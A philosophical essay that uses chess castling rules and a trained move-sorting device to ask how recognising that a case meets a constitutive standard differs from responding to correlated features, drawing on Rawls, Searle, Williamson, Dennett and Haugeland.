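# Recognising that a case meets a constitutive standard and recognising a pattern

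## The question, with an example from chess

Many activities have standards built into them. A chess move is legal or illegal, a sum is right or wrong, a French sentence is grammatical or ungrammatical, and anyone who ignored those standards altogether would no longer be playing chess, adding or speaking French. Philosophers call a standard constitutive when it is part of what a kind of thing or activity is, so that we assess things of that kind by it. People can often see whether a case meets such a standard. But cases that meet a standard also tend to look alike, and a device that reacts to that resemblance can produce the same answers. How does recognising that a case meets a standard differ from reacting to features that usually go with meeting it? Philosophers of mind and language have long argued over this question, which now arises for AI systems that learn from examples.

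Chess is a convenient first example because its rules are short and explicit. Under the international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), a move is legal when it meets the relevant requirements of nine numbered articles on how the pieces move, and illegal otherwise.

### Two judges of chess moves

Suppose a player who knows these rules sits next to a sorter, which is a box with a camera and a lamp. Engineers showed the sorter many thousands of positions, each with a proposed move labelled "legal" or "illegal", and adjusted its settings until the lamp lit for the illegal moves and stayed dark for the legal ones. The lamp has matched the player's judgement on every position tried so far.

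Suppose, though, that the sorter's settings amount to a shortcut for castling. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. The Laws forbid castling while an enemy piece attacks the square the king is on, the square it crosses or the square it lands on. An attack on the rook does not matter. The sorter's lamp lights when an enemy piece attacks any square from the king's to the rook's, which gives the same result in most games.

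The two kinds of recognition do not always give the same result. Suppose White's king is on e1 and a white rook is on h1, neither has moved, and the squares between them are empty. A black bishop on b7 attacks the rook along a clear diagonal. If no other piece interferes, White may castle, and the player says so and the lamp lights.

Positions like this are rare enough for a long run of tests to miss them. Winter, in *Castling in Chess*, records that the grandmaster Viktor Korchnoi asked the arbiter during a 1974 match whether he could castle with his rook under attack. Korchnoi later wrote that he had never needed to in some 2,500 games, though a correspondent of Winter's then found a 1956 game in which he had. The test sets in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) show a similar gap. The side to move was in check in only two (0.4 per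 cent) of 500 positions resembling ordinary play, but in 54 per cent of 500 positions with randomly placed pieces. On the random boards, the language models under test made between 57 and 97 per cent of their illegal moves while in check. The ordinary set would barely have revealed that a sorter had no way of handling check. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a trained network chose legal moves every time on ordinary boards and 90.2 per cent of the time on boards crowded with knights and rooks.

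Sometimes the board does not show whether castling is legal. A king that has moved and come back to e1 has lost the right to castle, so castling may be legal in one game and illegal in another with the same diagram. A sorter that receives only the diagram must get one of the two cases wrong, while the player can ask to see the record of the game.

The two judges also differ in what counts as a mistake. If the player declares the castling illegal, she is wrong about chess, even if she has a perfectly clear idea of the wrong rule. Very strong players have made this mistake. Cecil Purdy reported that the Soviet grandmaster Yuri Averbakh, his opponent in Adelaide in 1960, objected when Purdy castled because the rook had crossed a square under attack. The sorter's lamp would have lit too. Nobody took Averbakh's objection as a correct judgment about a slightly different game.

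It is less clear whether the sorter made a mistake. By the Laws, its lamp should not have lit, and engineers who built the box to help arbiters would call that a fault. Yet it lit when an enemy piece attacked a square between king and rook, as it had in every earlier case. Suppose also that the clerk who supplied the labels shared Averbakh's misunderstanding, but that no position in the training set revealed it. Then the lamp gave the answer the clerk would have given. Nothing said so far about the sorter makes the Laws the standard for its success, rather than the clerk's understanding of them or the feature the lamp reacts to.

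When someone points out the mistake, the player looks again, withdraws the verdict and, if she is careful, reconsiders other verdicts she reached for the same reason. She can also refuse to withdraw it if her critic has the rule wrong. The sorter does nothing until the engineers give it a corrected label and adjust its settings, and a false label would have changed those settings just as easily. After the correction, its lamp stays dark for this position and probably for others like it.

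This looks like the most telling of the differences, and Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, treats a readiness to correct oneself as part of genuine rule-following. Huemer cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one can see a speaker correct a slip of the tongue without knowing the language. But Huemer adds that this may work only because the speaker is so like us, and that an observer may be unable to tell when the organism or system is very different. The worry is fair, because we could easily attach a printer to the sorter and have it print an acknowledgement of error after every new label.

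### Some terms

A pattern can be defined as an arrangement with enough order to be described more briefly than element by element, or as an arrangement that a recogniser can pick out. An arrangement may fit one definition without fitting the other. White's eight pawns at the start of a game fit both, because "a full row on the second rank" replaces eight separate entries and a camera can easily pick out the row. A correlate is a feature that usually accompanies meeting or failing to meet a standard, but is not what meeting or failing to meet it consists in. An attack on the rook's side of the castling path is a correlate of illegal castling. Differential response is a reliable tendency to react one way to some things and another way to others, as the sorter's lamp does.

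To accord with a rule is to behave as it requires, for whatever reason. A toddler who happens to push a bishop along a diagonal accords with the rule for bishops. Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following* that any action accords with infinitely many rules of the form "do this if such-and-such is the case", since any truth can replace "such-and-such is the case". For example, a player who castles on a Tuesday accords with the rule "castle if it is Tuesday". To follow a rule is to behave as it requires because it requires it. A player who wants to move her bishop to the square beside it, but leaves it where it is because bishops keep to diagonals, is following the rule.

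Intentionality, in the philosopher's sense, is the property thoughts, perceptions and statements have of being about something. It has no special link with doing things on purpose. The player's thought that the black bishop attacks h1 is about that bishop and that square, and it is false if a pawn stands in the way. An article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the topic with the question of what makes a thought about horses and not about sheep. One can likewise ask what makes either judge's verdict about legality and not about attacks somewhere near the rook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the notion of accord applies to both rules and thoughts. A continuation of a series accords or fails to accord with "add 2", and a state of affairs accords or fails to accord with a belief. An argument that no fact settles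 which rule a person is following may therefore also threaten the idea that some fact settles what the person thinks.

Finally, a system is answerable to a standard when its performances are correct or mistaken by that standard, and not only because an observer chose to measure them by it. The player's verdict on castling is answerable to the Laws in this sense. If someone slides a coffee cup across the board, an observer may remark that it moved like a bishop, but the cup is not answerable to the Laws, because it would have made no mistake if it had moved like nothing in chess. Brandom (2014) traces this idea to Immanuel Kant. On Brandom's reading, Kant held that judgments and actions differ from the doings of merely natural creatures because they are open to a distinctive kind of assessment and we are responsible for them.

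Kant also drew an early version of the distinction between according with a rule and following it. A passage of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, reproduced in Pomona College's *Kant on the Will, Again* (2023), says that all natural things work according to laws, but rational beings alone can act "in accordance with the representation of laws". *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*, by Stout, explains the contrast with a piece of iron. Iron is sensitive to moisture, but not to the rule that describes how it rusts. If the rule were rewritten in the textbooks, the iron would rust as before. When the rules change for a rational agent, Stout argues, the agent's behaviour changes. Winter's collection has an example from chess. Before castling in a 1986 game, Alexander Beliavsky checked with the arbiter that the move was allowed, and explained that FIDE changed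 its rules so often that he was not sure. The sorter's lamp would respond as before after any rule change, unless the engineers retrained the sorter. If they retrained it after every change, the lamp would track the rules as well as Beliavsky did, and one would have to decide whether the sorter was now sensitive to the rules or only the engineers were.

### Three questions

It helps to take the problem apart into three questions, because an answer to one need not answer the others.

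*What makes this standard the one that applies?* Everything Averbakh had done at the board before that day in Adelaide might have fitted both the Laws and a variant in which the rook, too, must avoid attacked squares when castling. If we call his objection a mistake, we are judging it by the Laws, although the variant was closer to what he had in mind, so something must make the Laws the right standard.

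*What makes a system guided by the standard?* A standard can apply to someone it does not guide. A novice at a chess tournament might know none of the rules and copy each move from a game on the next board. The rules still apply to him, since the arbiter will penalise him for an illegal move. As long as the copying works, all his moves are legal, but their legality plays no part in why he makes them.

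What makes a deviation an error rather than just a different response? Say a bishop ends up on a square that no bishop could have reached from where it stood. If the player's sleeve brushed it there, FIDE's rules treat it as a displaced piece, and she puts it back while her own clock runs. If she moved it there and pressed her clock, she has completed an illegal move. The earlier position goes back on the board, her opponent gets two extra minutes, and a second such move normally loses her the game. The bishop is on the same square in both cases, but she has played wrongly only in the second (whether she has made a chess move at all is a separate question).

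Philosophers writing about rules make similar divisions, though they disagree on how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates the demand that something determine which applications of a word are correct from a further demand about normativity. Some philosophers think this further demand is about how one ought to use the word, and others think it is about what guides and justifies the speaker in using it.

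### Verdicts and mechanisms

The two judges may have agreed on every position tried so far and still disagree on the next one. That could not happen with a table that listed every possible position with its history and every move one might propose in it, each correctly marked legal or illegal. Its marks would never differ from the player's verdicts. But they would fit equally well a religious ceremony that allowed exactly the moves chess allows, so the verdicts alone do not make chess the standard that applies. They do not show guidance either, since the novice with the good view of the next board also gets everything right. A misprint in the table would be a mistake because people made the table to record which moves are legal, whereas the same marks left by spilt ink would be neither right nor wrong.

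The natural reply is to examine the sorter's internal workings instead of comparing its verdicts. This does help show what guides it. If nothing in the sorter registers the king's path separately from the rook's, the actual castling rule cannot be guiding it, however accurate its verdicts are.

Finding the right sort of mechanism may still not be enough. A conventional chess program works out the legal moves by applying the rules to each piece in turn. This is much closer to the text of the Laws than the method of a strong player, who mostly just sees that a move is impossible. If resemblance to the rulebook were what mattered, the program would be the better rule-follower. Huemer, drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, holds that such programs act in accordance with the rules without following them, because winning and losing do not matter to them. One can reject that view, but not by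 describing the mechanism, since Huemer could accept the whole description.

An exact physical description also doesn't determine what counts as an error. Suppose a worn contact makes a chess computer accept castling out of check. An exact description of its circuits, including the worn contact, would equally describe a machine in perfect order for a game that allows castling out of check. Anyone who calls the contact a defect has already decided which game the machine is for, based on something other than the circuits, such as what the manufacturer built it to do or how its owners use it. Similarly, an exact description of the player's brain could explain why she called the castling illegal without making that verdict a mistake.

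## What makes a standard constitutive

Averbakh's objection to Purdy's castling was a mistake because the Laws of Chess define castling. Many rules do not define what they regulate. For example, a rule against talking in a library regulates talking, which people did long before libraries existed. Philosophers have tried for over a century to explain how the two kinds of rule differ. The difference matters for the sorter, whose settings came from past cases rather than from a definition.

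### Rules that summarise and rules that define

*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) describes two ways of thinking about rules. On the summary view, a rule is a record of decisions people have already made on other grounds. In Rawls's example, a fatally ill person asks someone about the illness. The person asked weighs the likely consequences, decides not to answer truthfully, decides similar cases the same way, and ends up with the rule that one should not tell. The rule saves time, but its user may set it aside when a case looks unusual, since it can only be as good as the decisions behind it. People can be fatally ill, and ask about their illness, whether or not anyone has such a rule.

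On the practice view, the rules of a practice come before the actions they define. Anyone can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood, but nobody can steal a base or strike out except in a game of baseball. A person who slides into a bag in an empty field has not stolen a base, even if it looks the same. Rawls also imagines a batter who asks "Can I have four strikes?" People would assume that he wanted to know the rule. If he said he meant that four strikes would be best on this occasion, they would take it as a joke. He can argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but he cannot treat the three-strike rule as advice to weigh against other advice.

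The sorter fits the summary view rather well, since its settings summarise the clerk's labels much as the rule about dying patients summarises earlier decisions. But the labels were verdicts under the Laws. The settings are a poor summary of which castlings are legal when an enemy piece attacks only the rook. The Laws can't fail in this way, because nothing settled which castlings were legal until there were rules for castling.

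John Searle, a philosopher of language, gave the distinction its usual names in the 1960s. Regulative rules govern behaviour that exists independently of them, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules make possible the behaviour they govern, and Searle's formula for them is "X counts as Y in context C". In one of his examples, certain printed bills count as money in the United States. For castling, X would be the double move of king and rook, Y would be castling, and C would be a game of chess in which the conditions for castling hold. García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, notes that the Polish legal scholar Czesław Znamierowski had drawn a strikingly similar distinction in the 1920s, and Adolf Reinach had done so a decade before that.

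Searle admitted that he found the distinction hard to clarify. In *Constitutive Rules*, Reiland discusses a test Searle offered, based on how we can describe what people do. "She ate with a fork" could be true without any rules of etiquette, but "she castled" could not be true without the rules of chess. Reiland objects that traffic rules also make new descriptions possible, such as "a legal right turn". Searle wanted to set such phrases aside as appraisals, but Reiland suspects that words like "checkmate" are also just new terms for things the rules have already constituted.

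### Whether constitutive rules are regulative rules with a new name

If the new words add so little, perhaps constitutive rules are nothing special. Hindriks and Guala (2014) argue for this in *Institutions, Rules and Equilibria*, using a simplified form of property. Two people want to use the same piece of land, and both do badly if they fight over it. Each therefore uses the land if she got there first and keeps off it otherwise. Neither could do better by changing only her own strategy. Hindriks and Guala sum up the two strategies in a single regulative rule: whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use.

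They then split this rule in two by introducing the word "property": if a person is first to occupy a piece of land, it is her property, and if a piece of land is her property, she has the right to use it. Together the two rules fit Searle's formula, but they add no requirements to the original rule. Removing the word "property" turns them back into that single rule. Hindriks and Guala conclude that a constitutive rule is a regulative rule with an added term, and that the term is useful mainly because it conveys a lot of information in one word.

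We can apply the same procedure to castling. The starting rule must not contain the word "castling", so it might be: if neither king nor rook has moved, no piece stands between them, and no enemy piece attacks any square the king starts on, crosses or lands on, then a player may on her turn move the king two squares towards the rook and put the rook on the square the king crossed. We can split this rule in two. If those conditions hold, castling is available to her. If castling is available, she may move the two pieces in this way. So we can do without the word "castling", as Hindriks and Guala would expect.

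The long version still mentions kings, rooks, turns and attacks. Players who have lost a king can use a salt cellar, so a description of the piece's shape could not replace the word "king". The replacement would have to describe everything the piece may do and how threats to it end the game. Replacing "attack" would require a description of the moves that enemy pieces could make, and so on through the Laws. The finished version would permit people to slide certain objects about in certain ways, but people with no interest in chess may already slide them about however they like. The permission makes a difference only in a game that forbids other moves. So the reduction can remove the vocabulary of chess, but the players still need the whole system of rules.

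Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, rejects the reduction on other grounds. The two strategies are instructions to use the land or keep off it, while the rule that supposedly summarises them gives the first occupier a right. Searle asks where that right comes from. An owner, after all, is not instructed to use her land. This is a good objection to the step from the strategies to the rule. It is a weaker objection to splitting the rule, because a rule that already states what people have a right to do, or what a player *may* do, permits the same things with or without the new word.

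The legal scholar Roversi argues that regulative rules with extra terminology cannot explain how participants react to an institution's underlying purpose. For example, if the Laws of chess did not require the king and rook to be on the same rank for castling, a player could promote a pawn to a rook on e8, at the far end of her king's file, and "castle" up the board with it, since that rook has never moved. Other players would protest that this is not what castling is for, which would be an odd complaint if "castling" were only an abbreviation. A defender of reducing constitutive rules to regulative ones could answer that the players are protesting about the purpose of the permission that the word abbreviates, which existed before the word did. That answer seems adequate for this case, but it treats the permission as part of a larger game with a point of its own.

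García-Carpintero also thinks that Searle's formula is a bad guide. "Castle only if the king is not in check" is an instruction, but one can easily reword it as "a move counts as castling only if the king is not in check", and the same is true of any other instruction. So the grammar of a rule does not show whether it is constitutive. A rule is constitutive if it helps to make the activity what it is. García-Carpintero's example of a rule that merely regulates chess is the one requiring players to press the clock with the hand that moved the piece.

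### How anyone can break the rules

When the castling rule is worded as an instruction, a player who castles out of check has castled when she should not have, whereas under the "counts as" wording she has not castled at all. Reading all the rules of chess in the second way creates a puzzle. Searle wrote that playing chess consists in acting in accordance with its rules, or at least with a large subset of them. Without that qualification, someone who makes an illegal move is no longer playing chess. But someone who is not playing chess cannot break its rules, so nobody could ever break them, and arbiters could never penalise anyone for doing so.

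J. L. Austin distinguished misfires, in which the act is not performed, from abuses, in which it is performed insincerely. If a man who is already married goes through a second wedding, he has not married again, so the wedding is a misfire. Promising to repay a loan with no intention of doing so is an abuse, since the man has still made a promise.

García-Carpintero argues that breaking a rule of a game is normally an abuse. The Hall of Fame baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry is widely believed to have thrown illegal spitballs throughout his career. If breaking a rule ended the game, neither he nor his teammates would have played in those games. Chess also allows for violations. Under American rules that García-Carpintero cites, an illegal move stands and the game continues if the players discover the move only after each of them has made ten more.

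Reiland thinks many rules of chess are harder to break than this. If a player moves a pawn that has already moved two squares forward on a later turn, the pawn is physically somewhere new, but the position in the game has not changed. Chess software refuses the move. Castling with both hands is different, because the game does reach a new position and the player incurs a penalty. Reiland describes an incident at the 2017 World Blitz Championship, where Magnus Carlsen gave check with a rook and his opponent, Ernesto Inarkiev, illegally replied by giving check with a knight. Carlsen, short of time, moved his king, and Inarkiev called the arbiter. The final ruling was that play should resume from the last legal position.

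That ruling suggests that Inarkiev's knight move did not count as a step in the game, but not that he had stopped playing. By Reiland's account, the rules would have let Carlsen claim a win, and one can only win against someone who is playing. It seems that an event's rules can decide whether an illegal move changes the position, but this is a separate question from whether the person who made the move is playing chess.

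Reiland proposes that to play a game is to make its moves while accepting the rules as in force. Moving the pieces in accordance with the rules is not enough, as Reiland shows. Someone who knows nothing about chess can make a legal move by accident, like the toddler with the bishop, and an assistant who knows the rules perfectly can reproduce someone else's game on a large demonstration board without playing. Trying to obey the rules is not necessary either, because a basketball player may foul an opponent on purpose when good strategy calls for it, and the foul is part of the game. Accepting the rules is a commitment that, like a promise, one can make without intending to keep it.

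Ishani Maitra, a critic of the comparison between games and speech, invented a batter much like the one Rawls imagined. Derek admits that he has had three strikes but refuses to leave because, he says, the spectators would enjoy a fourth. Maitra thinks that he has stopped playing baseball because he is breaking the rule so flagrantly. Reiland agrees that he has stopped, but the basketball player's foul can be just as deliberate and open. Reiland instead attributes this to Derek no longer accepting the three-strike rule. García-Carpintero treats spoilsports similarly. One of them, a character in the philosopher Bernard Suits's book on games, has been checkmated and waves his king in the air to prove that it can still move. García-Carpintero holds that playing requires a commitment to answering to the rules, which a cheat can have even while breaking them but the spoilsport lacks. Haugeland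 gives commitment to standards an even larger role.

Reiland's claim that nobody can accept a rule without grasping it needs adjusting. Averbakh had the castling rule wrong, yet it applied to him and he was still playing chess. The rules also bind the novice who copies his moves, because he entered the tournament. It seems more accurate to say that such people accept the rules of chess, whatever those turn out to be, much as people agree to contracts they have not read. If so, something other than their own understanding of the rules must determine which rules they have accepted.

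### Belonging to a kind and being good of that kind

The puzzle about illegal moves gets much of its force from confusing what makes something a thing of a certain kind with what makes it a good one. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses the example of a house. A house is meant to be a habitable shelter, so one with a leaking roof and gaps in its walls is a bad house, but it is still a house. We judge it by how well it shelters people because it is a house. A sound house that blocks the neighbours' view of a lake may be a nuisance, but that does not make it a bad house.

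A definition can include a standard without excluding everything that fails to meet it. "A house is a building that keeps people dry" excludes a leaking house, but "a house is a building that we should judge by how well it shelters people" does not. García-Carpintero defines castling in the second way, as a kind of move that is forbidden when the king is in check. On this definition, a player who castles out of check has still castled, but illegally. There must still be some limit to how badly a thing can fail the standard and count as one of its kind. A heap of bricks is not a house, and waving a king in the air is not a chess move.

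Timothy Williamson applied the same idea to speech in 1996. To assert something is to state it flatly rather than guess or suggest it. Williamson proposed that a single rule makes assertion what it is, namely that one must assert something only if one knows it. Suppose a traveller asks when the next train leaves, and a stranger who has no idea says "at nine". The stranger has still made an assertion, but has broken the rule. "You didn't know that" is a fair complaint even if the train does leave at nine, because a statement can be true without the speaker knowing it, although truth and knowledge usually go together.

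Reiland points out that Williamson's wording cannot be quite right, since it uses the word "assert" in the rule that is supposed to create asserting. Reiland restates it as a rule about saying: a person may say something if and only if she knows it. To assert is to say something while accepting that rule, and to conjecture is to say it while accepting a more lenient rule that requires only some reason to believe it. So the same words, spoken on the same evidence, can be a good conjecture but a bad assertion.

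Herman Cappelen has objected to this account of assertion because people hardly ever classify what they say as assertions, which would be strange if they judged ordinary statements by a special rule for asserting. Reiland replies that speakers might choose which rule to put in force. If so, there is no reason to expect most statements to be assertions. But that makes the theory harder to test, since we would need an independent way to tell which rule a speaker had chosen.

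### Whether there must be a way to fail

Williamson remarks that forbidding people to assert what they do not know would be pointless if they could not do it. In a 2004 article on practical reason and the possibility of error, Douglas Lavin discussed the general condition that someone is subject to a standard only if she can fail to meet it. This would explain why laws of nature are not standards for the things they describe, since iron cannot rust incorrectly. It would also disqualify a supposed rule such as "make whatever move you make". Such a rule would leave empty what Haugeland calls the "excluded zone", the range of things that people could recognise in a domain but that its standards rule out.

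The condition is awkward for philosophers who derive standards from the nature of a thing. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, cites Lavin and several others on the worry that, if the standards of agency are constitutive of it, only perfect agents could exist and nobody could be criticised for falling short. One answer, suggested by Korsgaard's example of a house, is that an agent might be something we properly judge by those standards, whether or not it fully meets them.

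The condition may be false. Kant described a holy will, which is so good that it cannot choose wrongly. He denied that there is anything such a will "ought" to do, yet he thought the moral law still held for it. If that makes sense, a being can be subject to a standard that it cannot fail to meet. One can raise the same objection without theology. If someone proved that a certain chess program could never make an illegal move, its moves would surely still be legal.

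"Can fail" has a weaker and a stronger reading, roughly as Lavin distinguished them. On the weaker reading, the standard only has to rule something out. The rules of chess forbid castling out of check, so they meet this condition even when applied to the flawless program. On the stronger reading, the program itself must be capable of castling out of check. Since the flawless program can't, it is not subject to the rules. The weaker reading seems sufficient for calling a move correct. The stronger one is more plausible when we say that a standard guides someone, because telling people not to do what they could never do gives them no guidance.

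Even on the stronger reading, it matters what exactly the person can get wrong. Someone playing on software that refuses illegal moves cannot make one, but she can believe that castling is legal, try it, and learn that it isn't. Neither reading gives a sufficient condition for being subject to a standard, since even the coffee cup can move in ways that the rule for bishops forbids.

### Why care about a constitutive standard?

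Even if a standard belongs to an activity and people can fail to meet it, they might still ask why they should care about it. The question is most pressing for constitutivism, the view that certain standards have authority over all agents simply because they are agents. Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself as an agent, while David Velleman holds that action aims at intelligibility. Both derive standards for action from these accounts. David Enoch responded in 2006 by inventing the "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever feature is supposed to be essential to agency. If told that nobody can act without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent replies that he is content not to act.

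Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the reasoning behind this in detail. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Grant that some standard is constitutive of agency, so that it governs every agent.
2. A standard that is constitutive of an activity gives a person reasons to act only if she has a reason to take part in that activity.
3. The same goes for agency, so its standard gives her reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent and not a shmagent.
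4. The standard of agency cannot provide that reason, because it has authority only over agents.
5. So the standards constitutive of agency leave at least one question about reasons unanswered, and they cannot be the source of all reasons.

The claim about activities in general rests on an analogy with chess. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but if the building is about to collapse, the player should get out. The correctness of the move matters to her only if she has some reason to be playing. Rawls had separated two similar questions about punishment. A father whose son asks why J was put in jail can answer that J robbed a bank. But if the son asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father has to say what jails are good for.

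Constitutivists mostly reply that agency is not like chess. A chess player can step back from the game and consider whether to continue, but Ferrero argues that nobody can step back from agency in this way, for two reasons. First, every other activity falls within agency, since to play chess or make a promise is already to act. Second, only agents can weigh up the reasons for being an agent. If the shmagent sincerely demands a reason and is prepared to consider the answer, he is already an agent, and if he demands nothing, it is hard to see what challenge he has made.

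Silverstein is also a constitutivist, but denies that agency is inescapable. People escape it whenever they fall asleep, and a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save his comrades ends his agency for good. Agency can be escapable even though one can only leave it on purpose by acting, just as one can leave an office even though one has to do something in it, such as standing up, to get out. Ferrero agrees that people can give up agency in these ways, and argues only that an agent who considers doing so is still weighing reasons. Silverstein prefers to say that an agent can sensibly ask whether to stop being one, and that by the standards of agency the answer may even be yes, but that there is no standpoint outside agency from which it makes sense to ask what one has reason to do.

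Enoch denies that being unable to avoid something gives it any authority. Silverstein finds some force in this. If someone is falling from a great height and cannot stop, there is little point in asking whether she should be falling, but that does not give her a reason to fall. The appeal to inescapability therefore gives good grounds for doubting that anyone could demand reasons from outside agency, but it leaves open why the standards of agency provide reasons to those inside it.

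People can give up chess and can avoid making assertions, so this reply cannot show that everyone has a reason to care about the standards of either. But Enoch's argument is about reasons for acting, and it allows for correct and incorrect moves in chess. If the player in the collapsing building castles out of check before she runs, her move is illegal, even though nobody has any reason to care. Likewise, Averbakh's objection was mistaken whether or not he had good reasons for playing Purdy in Adelaide.

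## What a pattern is and how recognition differs from response

The sorter's shortcut for castling reproduces every castling label the clerk gave it, and so does the rule in the Laws. The training set therefore contains at least two patterns, and the sorter learned the shortcut. Calling that the wrong pattern assumes that something ranks the rule above the shortcut, and it is not obvious that anything about patterns themselves could do that.

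### Patterns as shorter descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) approaches the question of whether beliefs really exist through a simpler example, six printed rectangular frames of black and white dots, labelled A to F. The same program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, which makes five black bars. It also spoiled some of the dots at random, and Dennett varied the amount of this noise. Frames A and C both have 25 per cent noise, though in different places. The bars are almost perfect in D and invisible in F.

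The least efficient way to send someone a frame is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls such a list a bit map. Frame D can be sent in a much shorter message that describes the bars and then lists the exceptions ("dots 57, 88, . . ."). Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if nothing shorter than a full listing will reproduce it. Data therefore contain a pattern if there is a more efficient description of them than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

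Noise reduces the saving. If nine dots have the wrong colour, listing them takes about 90 bits, since a number up to 900 needs ten bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 this way would take 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. A more efficient code still saves something. There are roughly 2^725 ways to choose 225 dots out of 900, so about 725 bits are enough to identify the wrong ones. When half the dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take nearly 900 bits, and describing the bars as well removes any remaining saving. Dennett says much the same of frame F.

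Sending only the letter "F" in place of a frame's bit map would not shorten transmissions overall. The receiver would need a name for every possible frame, and there are so many frames that the names would on the whole be as long as the bit maps.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, considers the string 0110111001101110. He scores a proposed pattern by adding its length to the number of digits it gets wrong, so the lower the score, the better. "Repeat 01 eight times" scores 2 + 10 = 12, "repeat 01101111 twice" scores 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the string scores 16, so the second is the best of the three. He does not list "repeat 01101110 twice", which reproduces the string exactly and would score 8. On Dennett's criterion, that pattern is in the string whether or not anyone lists it. We cannot always find the best pattern by calculation,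 because no general procedure computes the length of the shortest description.

People differ in which patterns they can see. If someone rewrote a noisy frame in hexadecimal digits, we would struggle to tell it from a random series, although the order would still be there. Dennett also mentions Adriaan de Groot's research on chess, in which experts accurately recalled positions from real games after a glance but did much worse when the same pieces were placed at random. Novices found both boards equally hard.

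### Beliefs, and two patterns in the same data

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It has a grid of cells, each on or off, and one rule that determines their state at the next tick. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. The cells don't move, but a group of five called a glider reappears a little further along the diagonal every few ticks, and another configuration, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a great deal without working out each cell, as long as no stray "on" cells interfere.

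In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts and have it play chess against itself. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine of this kind would need about 10^13 cells. An observer who had no idea what it was would see a haze of dots, while one who realised that it was playing chess could work out a good move for White and predict which stream of gliders would come out next.

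Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way this chess player is. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that she will duck, because she believes it will hit her and does not want it to. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a matching pattern of structures, with the noise added on top, as in the six frames. Dennett replies with a second set of frames, which start as loose clusters of dots around five positions. A simple procedure then repeatedly picks three dots in a column at random and gives all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appear, although no step prints a bar. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies the idea to grammar in brains and neural networks, arguing that a linguistic theory can describe something real without matching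 any hard-coded circuit. Nefdt and Ladyman object that in the Game of Life the complex patterns come from simple rules. The reply is that beliefs and desires are also standard examples of real patterns, and what underlies them is notoriously complex.

On Dennett's view, the same data can contain more than one pattern. Suppose Jones and Brown both bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on a simple pattern of bars and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but his calculations take longer. Both get rich. Brown may say that his pattern is the real one, and Jones may answer that he would be broke if his own were an illusion.

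They could disagree about a person in the same way. Brown's account of what Ella believes and wants implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Brown was right this time, but Jones may have been right at other times when Brown was wrong, and studying the failures may not help either of them improve his account. Dennett accepts that there might then be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes.

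### Haugeland on what a recogniser can get right

Dennett also says that a pattern is "by definition" a candidate for pattern recognition. Haugeland's *Pattern and Being* (1993) points out that this definition is separate from the one about short descriptions. The hexadecimal digits have an order that no reader picks out, while most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how its elements are arranged.

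The problem with the second definition is that if a pattern is whatever some recogniser picks out, the recogniser can never pick out the wrong thing. An online reading group on the paper, which Streetlight (2016) opened in *Reading for Feburary*, gave the example of someone who plans a chess game in his head and announces that each time his phone rings, the phone has made the next move. He can "recognise" the whole game in the rings, but he would have recognised the same game in a dripping tap.

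Haugeland answers that recognition must be beholden to the thing recognised, while "the criteria of correctness are induced from above", that is, from the larger pattern to which the thing belongs. Suppose the crossbar of an "e" fails to print, leaving a mark that looks exactly like a "c". In "th_ cat sat", a reader correctly takes the mark for an "e". At the end of "musi_", the same mark would be a "c". A scanner that reported "c" both times would be wrong about the first, even though "c" better describes the ink.

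The surrounding word does not completely determine which letter a mark counts as, though. Dennett's article contains a deliberately garbled sentence about "the likely effoct thes santince wull hive" on a copy-editor. The editor knows that "effoct" should be "effect", but the fourth letter is plainly an "o". If she could count any mark as whatever letter the word needed, there would be no misspellings for her to correct. The word determines which letter should be there, but the reader must still be able to recognise when that letter is missing.

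Chess pieces work in a similar way. A salt cellar that replaces a lost king counts as a king because of its role in the game. But it must still move as a king does, and if someone slides it across the whole board, the others will object. Haugeland later named the two abilities involved mundane skill (telling that this is a king) and constitutive skill (telling that a king has been moved in a way the rules forbid).

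This goes further than Dennett's discussion of dots, since the dots in a frame are black or white regardless of the pattern they belong to. It also claims more about what exists. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) wrote that Haugeland saw him as contributing to ontology, the study of what exists, whereas he himself was shy of drawing ultimate conclusions about reality.

### Recognition and response

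In *Objective Perception*, Haugeland gives two reasons why recognising something takes more than responding to it differently from other things. Adams and Maher quote both reasons in full in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*.

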